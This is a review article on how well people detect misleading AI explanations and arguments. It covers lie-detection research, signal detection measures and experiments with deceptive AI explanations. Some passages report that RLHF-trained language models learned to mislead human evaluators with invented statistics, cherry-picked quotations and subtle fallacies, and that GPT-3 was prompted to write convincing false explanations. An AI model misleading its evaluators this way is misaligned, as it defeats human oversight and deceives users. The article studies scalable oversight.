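# Human ability to detect misleading AI explanations and arguments

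## What counts as detecting a misleading argument, and how it is measured

Researchers in psychology and AI safety mainly study how often people notice that an AI system's explanation or argument for an answer is false or subtly flawed. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge collections of text and can argue fluently on almost any subject. People tend to consult them on subjects they do not know well, so they lack the knowledge they would need to check the reply. Developers face a similar problem because they train models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters approve a convincing error, the model receives the same reward as it would for a right answer.

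Researchers still disagree about whether non-experts generally fail to detect misleading arguments that are fluent and confident, or fail only under certain conditions. They disagree partly because experiments have counted different things as detection. Here, a misleading argument is one that leads its reader towards a false conclusion through false claims, faulty reasoning or selectively presented truths, whether or not anyone intends it. Lay checking is a non-expert's attempt to tell whether an argument is sound, using ordinary time and tools.

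### Four ways to mislead

The most familiar case is the lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement that he or she believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires that they come to hold a false belief, and many philosophers hold that it also requires intention. They use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent, which makes it the safer word for machines whose intentions are in dispute.

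Someone who sincerely states a falsehood has made an honest error, and language models often produce the equivalent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes these errors to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. The model then states its guess as confidently as it would a correct answer. To distinguish honest errors from other false statements, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability a model assigns to a statement with what the model asserts. If assertions follow the probabilities, a false one is an honest error, and if they run systematically opposite, the model is lying. If the two are unrelated, the output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech indifferent to truth. Readers can't see these probabilities,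 and the same sentence can be a lie or an honest error.

An argument may also fail even if all its facts are true. *Fallacies*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the working definition that a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is. One of its examples is the argument that unemployment fell in the fourth quarter because the government eliminated the gasoline tax in the second. Both events may have happened, but the argument doesn't establish that one caused the other, since new machinery or foreign demand could equally explain the fall.

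Finally, paltering is misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company whose sales have grown for ten years but which expects no growth next year. A negotiator who mentions the ten years of growth but not the forecast has stated only facts. Paltering differs from a lie of omission because the palterer actively creates the false impression, rather than just failing to correct a mistake the other side made unaided.

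These distinctions matter because each case calls for a different kind of checking. Looking up the claim exposes a lie or an honest error. It doesn't help against a fallacy, which the reader has to catch by following the reasoning. It can even make a palter more convincing, because every statement in it is true. To catch a palter, the reader must ask what is missing, which is hard without already knowing the subject. AI output often mixes these types. For example, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes wrong answers that came with invented statistics, selectively chosen quotations and subtle causal fallacies.

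### Detection, persuasion and authorship

Detecting a misleading argument means judging it to be wrong. That judgment doesn't always match the argument's effect on the reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader gives a false answer a 30% chance of being right, then reads a clever case for it and raises that to 45%. Researchers would record a success because the reader still rejects the answer, even though the argument moved the reader most of the way to 50%. A person with firm prior views may also find no fault in a misleading argument and still not change their mind. They have resisted persuasion without detecting anything, and might have resisted a sound argument just as stubbornly.

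Studies of persuasion measure belief twice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared the odds people gave to a language model's answer before and after they talked with the model, and found that they moved less towards the answer when it was wrong. So people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but this doesn't establish that anyone found the flaw. Even rejecting a wrong answer may not establish that, because a generally suspicious checker will reject some wrong answers by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment that used language models as checkers, separately counts "right-reason hits", which are rejections that name the requirement the answer violated.

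A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Some experiments score how well participants judge the reasoning. *Label Over Logic* (2026), for instance, had 505 people judge arguments with and without fallacies. Other experiments score only whether participants reach the right answer. Someone who spots a fallacy in an argument for a true answer does well on the first kind of test, but may reject the answer and lose a point on the second.

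Recognising that a machine wrote a text is a different skill from detecting a misleading argument. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) scores people on telling AI conversation partners from human ones, using much the same calculations as studies of misleading arguments. But both people and machines can write sound or fraudulent proofs, so identifying the source does not establish whether an argument is misleading. A chatbot user, for example, knows that a machine wrote the answer but still has to decide whether to believe it.

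### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine a reader who goes through 200 arguments, half of them sound and half misleading, and accepts or rejects each one. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Reader rejects | Reader accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments | 60 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound arguments | 20 (false alarms) | 80 (correct acceptances) | 100 |

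Suppose a reader judges 100 misleading arguments and 100 sound ones, and rejects 60 of the misleading arguments and 20 of the sound ones. The hit rate is the share of misleading arguments the reader rejects, 60%, and the miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments the reader wrongly rejects, 20%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

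A more suspicious reader might reject 80 of the misleading arguments and 40 of the sound ones. Accuracy is again 70%. This second reader has a higher hit rate, but the 20 extra hits come with 20 extra false alarms. Researchers sometimes test people only on misleading items, which leaves false alarms unmeasured. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, criticise an experiment in which people who had watched a video about a manipulative technique became better at identifying it in a statement. Every test statement was manipulative, so nobody can tell whether the viewers had learned to recognise manipulation or would now have seen it in sound statements too.

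Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates ability from suspicion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea. Each item produces some inner impression in the judge; here, it is how dubious an argument seems. Misleading arguments seem more dubious on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reader rejects whatever exceeds a private threshold. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the distance between the reader's threshold and the neutral point, where neither verdict has an advantage. Both follow from the two rates:

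d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, larger shares are positive and smaller ones are negative. For the reader in the table, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. A d′ of zero would mean that the reader cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a positive c means that the reader leans towards acceptance. The suspicious reader also has a d′ of 1.09 but a c of −0.29, so this reader is equally able to tell the two kinds apart but leans towards rejection.

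Accuracy starts to understate ability when a reader leans strongly towards one answer. Someone who rejects only 33 of 100 misleading arguments and 6 of 100 sound ones still has a d′ of about 1.1, but an accuracy of 63.5%. In the extreme case, a reader who accepts all 200 arguments scores 50%. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula for a balanced test as accuracy = 0.5 + (hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, so anyone whose two rates are equal scores 50%. On an unbalanced test with 180 sound arguments and 20 misleading ones, believing everything scores 90%. The value of z is infinite at 0 and at 1, so most researchers set d′ to zero when both rates are 0 or both are 1. Real people also lean towards belief, though much less completely, and psychologists call this tendency truth bias.

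Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, a warning that chatbots make mistakes could lead readers to reject more arguments, both sound and misleading, without making them better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory assumes that readers' impressions of sound and misleading arguments follow bell curves of equal width. Simple accept-or-reject data cannot test these assumptions, and where they fail, d′ varies with how inclined the reader is to accept arguments.

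Many studies collect ratings instead of verdicts and compare the average rating of true and false items. The difference between these averages depends on how people use the scale, as well as on how well they tell the items apart. Higham and colleagues calculate that, with discriminability fixed at one standard deviation, the difference on a seven-point scale is 1.00 if people spread their ratings out and 2.18 if they mostly use the two ends. Higham and colleagues recommend instead the area under the ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false alarm rate at every possible threshold. This area is the chance that a judge would choose correctly if shown one true and one false item side by side.

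The side-by-side case is relevant to debate, in which two experts or AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge needs no threshold to choose between two arguments, so general credulity cannot distort the result in the same way. If the theory's assumptions hold, the reader in the table, who gets 70% right on single arguments, would get about 78% right on paired ones with no gain in ability. Raw accuracies from one-sided and two-sided experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

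Terminology varies between papers. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that people consider correct, because their "positive" means that the evaluator approved the output. In this report, that is a miss. Some psychologists make a similar choice. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* treats true information as the signal, so believing a falsehood counts as a "false alarm". *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tests AI models as judges, does the same. This coding leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

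### Confidence

People can also misjudge their own accuracy. Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. When a well-calibrated person gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. In principle, calibration is independent of discriminability. For example, a reader who cannot tell good arguments from bad and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, but is no use as a checker.

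A study can measure participants' confidence only if they have a reason to report it honestly, and often they don't. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, a checker earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence, and $2 for reporting 50% confidence. Someone with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but only $2 by admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the resulting figures as true probabilities.

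### Ground truth and the knowledge gap

All of these scores require ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenters know. Experimenters can get it by planting the errors themselves. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) showed 24 people 15 language-model answers to critical-thinking questions, eight correct and seven with planted errors. Experimenters can also establish the answer with more care than participants can take. QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, relies on the combined answers of three to five people working without a time limit. Researchers can check computer programs by running a set of tests.

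At the same time, participants must not know what the arguer knows, or they could ignore the argument and answer for themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) bases its research agenda on sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with a model on a task they could not do reliably alone, and experts then judge how well it went. The aim is to practice supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors while experts can still check the results.

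Experimenters usually create the knowledge gap between arguer and judge in one of three ways. The first is to hide the source, such as a story that the arguer has read and the judge has not. In a shopping version used by Liang and colleagues, the AI assistant can see a product's features but the customer sees only the price. The second is to limit time. Wen and colleagues let evaluators read the QuALITY passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave them only three minutes. Evaluators who checked programs had ten. The third is to choose facts that participants will not know. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists both QuALITY and GPQA, a test made up of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA's creators call it "Google-proof", meaning that a web search will not readily settle the answers.

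These handicaps differ in what they test. A reader without the source can still reason about the argument but has nothing to compare it with. A time limit mainly tests what people notice in a hurry. Unfamiliar science probably comes closest to the situation of a patient or client with a technical question, though the result depends heavily on what each participant already knows. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises a related complaint from critics of laboratory research on lie detection, that the judges cannot ask questions or check facts, whereas in ordinary life people mostly discover lies afterwards, through outside evidence. Readers in a hidden-text experiment also lack the usual means of checking, so a low hit rate may be a poor guide to how the same people would do with a few hours and a search engine.

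## How well people detect human liars

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people detect each other's lies. In the standard experiment, some participants (the senders) make true and false statements, usually on video, and others (the judges) say which are which. Half of the statements are normally lies, so a judge who guesses can expect to be right 50% of the time. These experiments cover only deliberate lying, which is one of the ways to mislead people, but they have produced a very stable result.

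### The 54% figure

Early reviews seemed to disagree about how well people detect lies. A 1980 summary of ten experiments put average accuracy at 57%, and a 2000 summary of 39 later studies found almost the same figure. Reviews of experiments in which judges rated honesty on a scale, instead of giving verdicts, found that truths scored around one standard deviation above lies, which would indicate a strong ability to detect lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined both kinds of experiment in a meta-analysis covering 206 documents and 24,483 judges. Among the 107 groups of judges who used rating scales, the average gap was only about 0.35 standard deviations, about a third of what the earlier reviews had found.

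Judges who classified statements as lies or truths were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 47% of lies (the hit rate) and 61% of truths, so they mistook 39% of truths for lies (the false alarm rate). z(0.47) is about −0.08 and z(0.39) is about −0.28, so d′, which measures how far apart lies and truths seem to the judge, is about 0.20. The criterion c is about 0.18, a mild bias towards believing statements. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. A reader who rejected 60% of misleading arguments and 20% of sound ones would have a d′ of 1.09.

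Few groups were far from the average. The best of 292 groups scored 73% and the worst 31%, but scores varied most among small studies, and Bond and DePaulo estimated the real standard deviation between studies at only 4.5 percentage points. They didn't conclude that people have no ability, because the small lead over chance is large relative to the differences between judges. By this measure, it exceeds about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. For someone deciding whether a particular person is lying, though, the percentage of correct judgments is more useful.

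Professionals whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than laypeople. In 19 of the studies, both groups assessed the same statements. The difference between them slightly favoured the laypeople but was not statistically significant.

In a typical study, about 41 judges watched 16 strangers for just under a minute each. Bond and DePaulo left out experiments that trained the judges, gave them aids such as a polygraph, or asked them to judge people they knew. The 54% figure therefore measures how well people judge strangers on the spot, from words and behaviour alone.

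### When lies are rare

Most people tell the truth most of the time, and this makes a weak detector much less useful. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 statements are lies and that a judge has the average hit and false alarm rates:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 235 | 265 | 500 |
| Truths | 3,705 | 5,795 | 9,500 |

The judge flags 3,940 statements as lies, but only 235 of them, or 6%, are, compared with 5% of all statements. Of the statements the judge calls true, 4.4% are lies. In experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that about 56% of "lie" verdicts were right. The judge is no worse at telling lies from truths when only 5% of statements are lies, but there are far more truths to flag by mistake. At that rate, even someone who caught 60% of lies and wrongly flagged only 20% of truths would be wrong in about 86% of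 accusations.

The judge in the table is right about 60% of the statements, whereas a person who believed everything would be right about 95%. So believing people by default is sensible if an occasional lie does little harm, but not if a single lie could be ruinous. The calculation assumes that judges don't become more trusting as lies become rarer, but Bond and DePaulo suspect they do. They add that liars who can choose their setting should pick one where people are trusting.

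### Why judges miss lies

One explanation is that lying has very few outward signs. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues to deception, such as vocal pitch and the length of an answer. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) report in *Deceptively simple* that several of the cues were associated with lying, but too weakly to be of much use. Truthful people vary a great deal in how they speak and move, and this variation hides the small average differences between them and liars.

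Even the small differences may be exaggerated. Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, describe the psychologist Timothy Luke's simulations of research in which studies are small and positive findings are more likely to be published. He found that such research could produce the existing literature even if no cue indicated lying. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that psychologists should stop looking for non-verbal signs of lying.

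People may also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 58 countries, most respondents in 51 of them thought that liars avoid eye contact, which is not a reliable sign of lying. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, examined whether people miss lies because of such false beliefs or because liars show too few signs. They found that the second explanation fits better, according to Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. If so, teaching people about body language should help little. This is consistent with an experiment that Brennen and Magnussen cite, in which participants trained to spot fleeting facial expressions and then watched real liars with a lot at stake. They scored below chance, as did participants without the training.

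Truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are, explains why judges did better on truths than on lies, but not why they did badly overall. Bond and DePaulo calculated that a judge with the average d′ of 0.24 and no bias would still be right only 54.8% of the time. More suspicion doesn't help much. Across studies, the groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. Professionals were more suspicious than laypeople, calling 52% of statements true compared with 56%, but they were no more accurate once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies.

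The bias is probably stronger in ordinary life than in these experiments. Judges called about 56% of statements true, but the experimenters had told them to decide each time whether the speaker was lying, which people seldom do in conversation. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built his truth-default theory on this point, proposing that people passively believe what others tell them, without considering whether it is false, until something makes them suspicious. In a rival account, the psychologist Chris Street treats the bias as an informed guess. According to Junger and colleagues, Street holds that people without better evidence rely on how common lies are in a given situation, so in some settings they lean towards disbelief. On either account, a listener who lacks specific evidence will usually accept an ordinary statement.

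The outcome also depends much more on who is speaking than on who is judging. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which covered 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. The meta-analysis estimated how consistent each person's scores were across different sets of statements, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.81 for how credible speakers seemed, 0.70 for how easily judges could read them, 0.75 for how readily judges believed others, and only 0.22 for how accurate judges were. So some people reliably look honest and some reliably trust others, but a judge who does well on one set of statements will not necessarily do well on the next.

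Law and colleagues looked for skilled judges in two further studies. In the first, English speakers judged people speaking German, so they couldn't use the meaning of the words. In the second, the judges were native German speakers. Neither study found consistent differences in skill. However, Wright and colleagues had 51 people take turns lying and judging in small groups, and found that those who lied well also tended to detect lies well.

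Judges can't easily tell when they are right, either. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.04 between confidence and accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 50 judges each watched ten interviews. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the interviewee was truthful, but with lower accuracy when the interviewee was lying. One would expect this pattern if people feel surest when they believe someone.

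### Objections to the laboratory studies

Critics have long complained that the judges in these experiments only watch the sender. Wright and colleagues consider this the most serious weakness and note that judge and sender interacted in only 9% of the studies in the 2006 meta-analysis. But talking to the sender doesn't seem to help by itself. Bond and DePaulo found 11 studies that compared people who talked to the sender with people who only watched, and the two groups told lies from truths about equally well. Those who talked to the sender were more inclined to believe them, perhaps because doubting someone to their face amounts to an accusation.

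Another complaint is that experimental lies are trivial. The experimenter has told the sender to lie, and little happens to senders who fail. A frightened liar with a lot to lose might give more away. Twenty studies that varied the sender's motivation offer some support for this, as judges did slightly better with motivated senders. But the advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo compared motivated and unmotivated senders across the whole literature. They also found that motivated people look more dishonest even when telling the truth.

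People do little better when the lies are about real crimes. Brennen and Magnussen review experiments with police interviews of suspects whose guilt other evidence later confirmed, and with televised appeals by relatives of crime victims, some of whom turned out to be the culprits. People judging these statements mostly scored close to chance in both settings. Wright and colleagues point out that most everyday lies are trivial, so low stakes do not make laboratory studies unrealistic in general.

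The objection that judges have no outside evidence is harder to answer, because in ordinary life people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. Junger and colleagues report figures from a 2002 study that asked people how they had discovered a lie. Information from third parties exposed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18%, and unprompted confessions 8%. Many of the rest came out through a combination of methods. People detected only 14.9% of the lies when they were told, and about 40% took more than a week to come out. The study can't show how often people catch lies, because nobody can report a lie they never discovered. But it suggests that the 54% figure leaves out most of the ways people discover lies.

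Bond and DePaulo reject the charges that the research is trivial or artificial, but they agree with the criticism that experimenters have removed the time, outside information and knowledge of motives that people use in everyday life.

### Content, questions and evidence

Judges detect lies slightly better when they are familiar with the sender. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the sender averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who had not. Background knowledge of the situation also helps, according to a review that Junger and colleagues cite. For example, someone who knows that a shop closes at five can reject a story about buying something there at six, however honest the speaker seems.

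Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, note that verbal cues, such as how detailed a statement is, distinguish lies from truths better than body language does. The theory is that memories of real events contain sights, sounds and circumstances that invented accounts lack. Law and colleagues cite research in which systematically analyzing a statement's content raised accuracy to 71%. But the method requires training, and Curci and colleagues doubt that jurors or judges could easily use it in court.

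Software that learns from labelled examples of true and false statements does about as well. Pfründer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 3,653 such models averaged 74% accuracy. This suggests that the words contain usable information that people miss when they rely on their impressions, perhaps because many weak cues add up. However, the software has an advantage over ordinary judges because it was trained on many similar, correctly labelled statements.

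Questions can make the differences between liars and truth-tellers larger. Liars prepare for the questions they expect, so one group of researchers asked people unexpected ones, such as a request to draw the layout of a place they claimed to have visited. Cash and colleagues report that 80% of liars and truth-tellers could be classified correctly from their answers. An interviewer can also hold back evidence until the suspect has given a full account. A liar who doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has may contradict it, while a truthful person has less reason to. Law and colleagues cite research in which disclosing evidence late increased the differences between what liars and truth-tellers said. Ordinary conversation may help so little because it rarely includes questions that would expose a liar.

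The 71% and 80% figures come from particular methods and rest on far narrower evidence than the 54% figure. They also measure how well people can detect lies with the right procedure, rather than how well they do unprompted.

Specific knowledge seems to matter in real fraud as well. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands and asked 958 who had escaped a fraud attempt what had saved them. The most common answer, at 69%, was that they recognised the fraud. People who relied on such knowledge were less likely to become victims, whereas general distrust and searching for more information were both associated with a higher risk. The association doesn't show that searching is harmful, because people who recognise a scam immediately don't need to look anything up, so those who do search may already be half convinced.

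### From liars to written arguments

Written AI arguments have no face or voice, so the findings about demeanour don't apply to them. Readers probably lose little without these cues. In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, judges with only a transcript did better than judges with silent video, and not significantly worse than judges who could hear the sender. But words might sometimes distract untrained listeners from better cues. Law and colleagues mention a study in which people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, detected lies better than other people did.

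The verbal cues don't transfer directly to language models either. Psychologists expect these cues because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and suppress the truth, and may feel guilty or afraid. A language model may have no intention to mislead, and an argument about chemistry or law doesn't recount a remembered event. Detail is a poor guide to truth if a model can supply it as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Pfründer and colleagues had a language model rewrite people's lies, and an automated lie detector classified most of the rewritten lies as truthful, but they did not test whether human readers would believe them.

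Detecting lies also differs from evaluating arguments, because a judge of liars decides whether speakers believe what they say, while a reader of an argument has to decide whether it is sound. Even a perfect lie detector would miss an honest error. But speakers in lie-detection studies often talk about private matters the judge cannot check, such as their opinions or whether they bounced a ball a few minutes earlier. Readers can at least follow an argument's reasoning and compare its claims with what they already know. The 54% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how well people will check AI arguments, and they could do better or worse.

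Truth bias is more likely to carry over, because it is a tendency of the reader rather than the speaker. If most of a chatbot's answers are correct, its users have as much reason to believe it by default as people have to believe each other in conversation, and normally nobody asks them to judge whether each answer is true. People also believe some kinds of statement more readily than others. Cash and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges tended to believe long descriptions and disbelieve short denials. In their own two experiments, with 241 students in all, judges were more inclined to believe statements that the speaker had practised, whether they were true or false. A chatbot's answers are often long and polished, so readers may be more inclined to believe them too, but these experiments used video clips of people describing simple actions.

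The finding that senders differ more than judges could also apply to arguments. If some misleading arguments fool nearly everyone and others fool almost nobody, the results of an experiment with only a few arguments will depend mostly on which ones it uses, no matter how many readers take part.

Outside evidence doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions, so it should help as much against a false claim from a machine as against a lie. But people have to look for it. In the Dutch fraud survey, only 7.8% of those who had escaped a fraud said they had looked for more information, although many of the others had recognised the fraud without it.

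## First experiments with misleading AI explanations, 2019–2022

Around 2019, researchers began to test how people respond when an AI system gives a wrong answer and explains it. They drew on older psychology research suggesting that people often accept explanations without examining them.

### Older research on bad explanations

In the most famous of these experiments, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one that applies to anyone at a copier ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

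| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but did not work for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, in which they agree to a request if it comes with a reason, and consider what the reason says only when the request takes some effort.

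Each of these percentages comes from only 15 to 25 people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones. The standard error is 19 points, so the difference could easily be chance. He also complains that popular accounts leave out the large favours and present "because" as a magic word. Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports three more copier experiments with 220 people. She didn't reproduce the original result, and people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. But Folkes had changed some of the wording, and Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

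People also overestimate how well they understand things, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips lower after trying to write out how the devices work than they had before. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same drop in 2013 when they asked people to explain political policies. Similarly, a reader may feel that an AI's explanation has made something clear without understanding it well enough to notice a gap.

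A third line of research began in 2008, when Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation attributed this to people's trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one just restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to the frontal lobe, which explained nothing. All three groups (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations. The neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices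 and students, but not to the experts.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that most attempts to replicate the early findings had failed, and argued that people find neuroscience persuasive mainly when it supports what they already believe. Some of the failures concerned a separate claim, that pictures of brains make scientific reasoning more convincing. According to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, two reviews and several other studies did not confirm that claim. The evidence is stronger for an effect of neuroscience in the text. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a small but statistically solid effect on laypeople.

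In their own online study, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of less expert participants, but Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. It may therefore make people readier to accept any explanation, without making them worse at telling good from bad. Length can have a similar appeal, since people tend to prefer longer explanations, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes. (Easy reading, or processing fluency, is another possible influence.)

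### Explanations that were meant to expose errors

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems give reasons for their outputs, had hoped that users who saw a system's reasons would follow its advice when the reasons made sense and reject it when they didn't. A typical explanation highlighted the words in a text that had most influenced the system's verdict.

Early results seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when the AI explained itself. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all these studies the AI was more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given better results still, so the improvement didn't show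 that people could recognise its mistakes.

They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words. For the exam questions, the researchers found no program that could write a reasonable explanation, so one of them wrote short arguments, including arguments for the wrong answers. This part of the study was in effect an early test of misleading arguments.

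The AI's advice made people more accurate. On beer reviews, their accuracy rose from 82% without the AI to 89% when they saw its answer and confidence. Accuracy was 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made them more willing to accept its advice.

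Book reviews were an exception, with explanations of the AI's answer improving accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. The AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 exam questions, and everyone working on a task saw the same items. The results may therefore depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

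As a remedy, the researchers also tried having the AI present the case for its second choice as well as its first when it was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. One reason may be that someone who rejects one of four answers to an exam question still has to find the right one among the other three.

### Explanations for deliberately false answers

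The AI in Bansal and colleagues' work made its own errors, but Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) deliberately made a system give false answers. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, they used a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative, reversed some of its verdicts, and highlighted words that supported the false verdict. For example, a warm review might be labelled "negative", with its few critical words highlighted. They also distorted the highlights themselves, but tested only software on those, not people.

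Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online but excluded 60 who had rushed or given the same answer every time. The remaining 140 each saw 25 reviews and rated their agreement with the program's classification on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 3.74 for the program's real classifications and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that people are often fooled individually but can detect deception collectively. This reading is generous, because both averages are on the "agree" side of the scale, and a group that voted on a typical reversed classification would probably still have accepted it.

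Why they did so badly is less clear. Participants could read the whole review, and in pilot studies by Bansal and colleagues, unaided people classified similar reviews correctly about 85% of the time. The highlights may have misled participants, or many participants may have clicked through without reading much. Schneider and colleagues didn't show anyone a verdict without highlights, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

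By 2022 a language model could write the false explanations itself. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT and far weaker than current ones. They had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" about news headlines, regardless of whether each headline was true. They selected and checked the results, which left 14 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The 128 participants judged each headline before and after reading an explanation, making 1,792 judgments in all. The scores below account for how sure people were of their answers.

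| Average accuracy | Before explanation | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over both kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. People apparently gave the two equal weight. Believing that an explanation came from an AI rather than a human fact-checker made no significant difference.

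Whether an explanation supported or disputed a headline seems to have mattered more than whether it was honest. Explanations that a headline was true moved people by 31 to 37 points, while explanations that it was false moved them by only 11 to 17. This is consistent with truth bias, but Danry and colleagues did not test for it, and 14 headlines are too few to settle the question.

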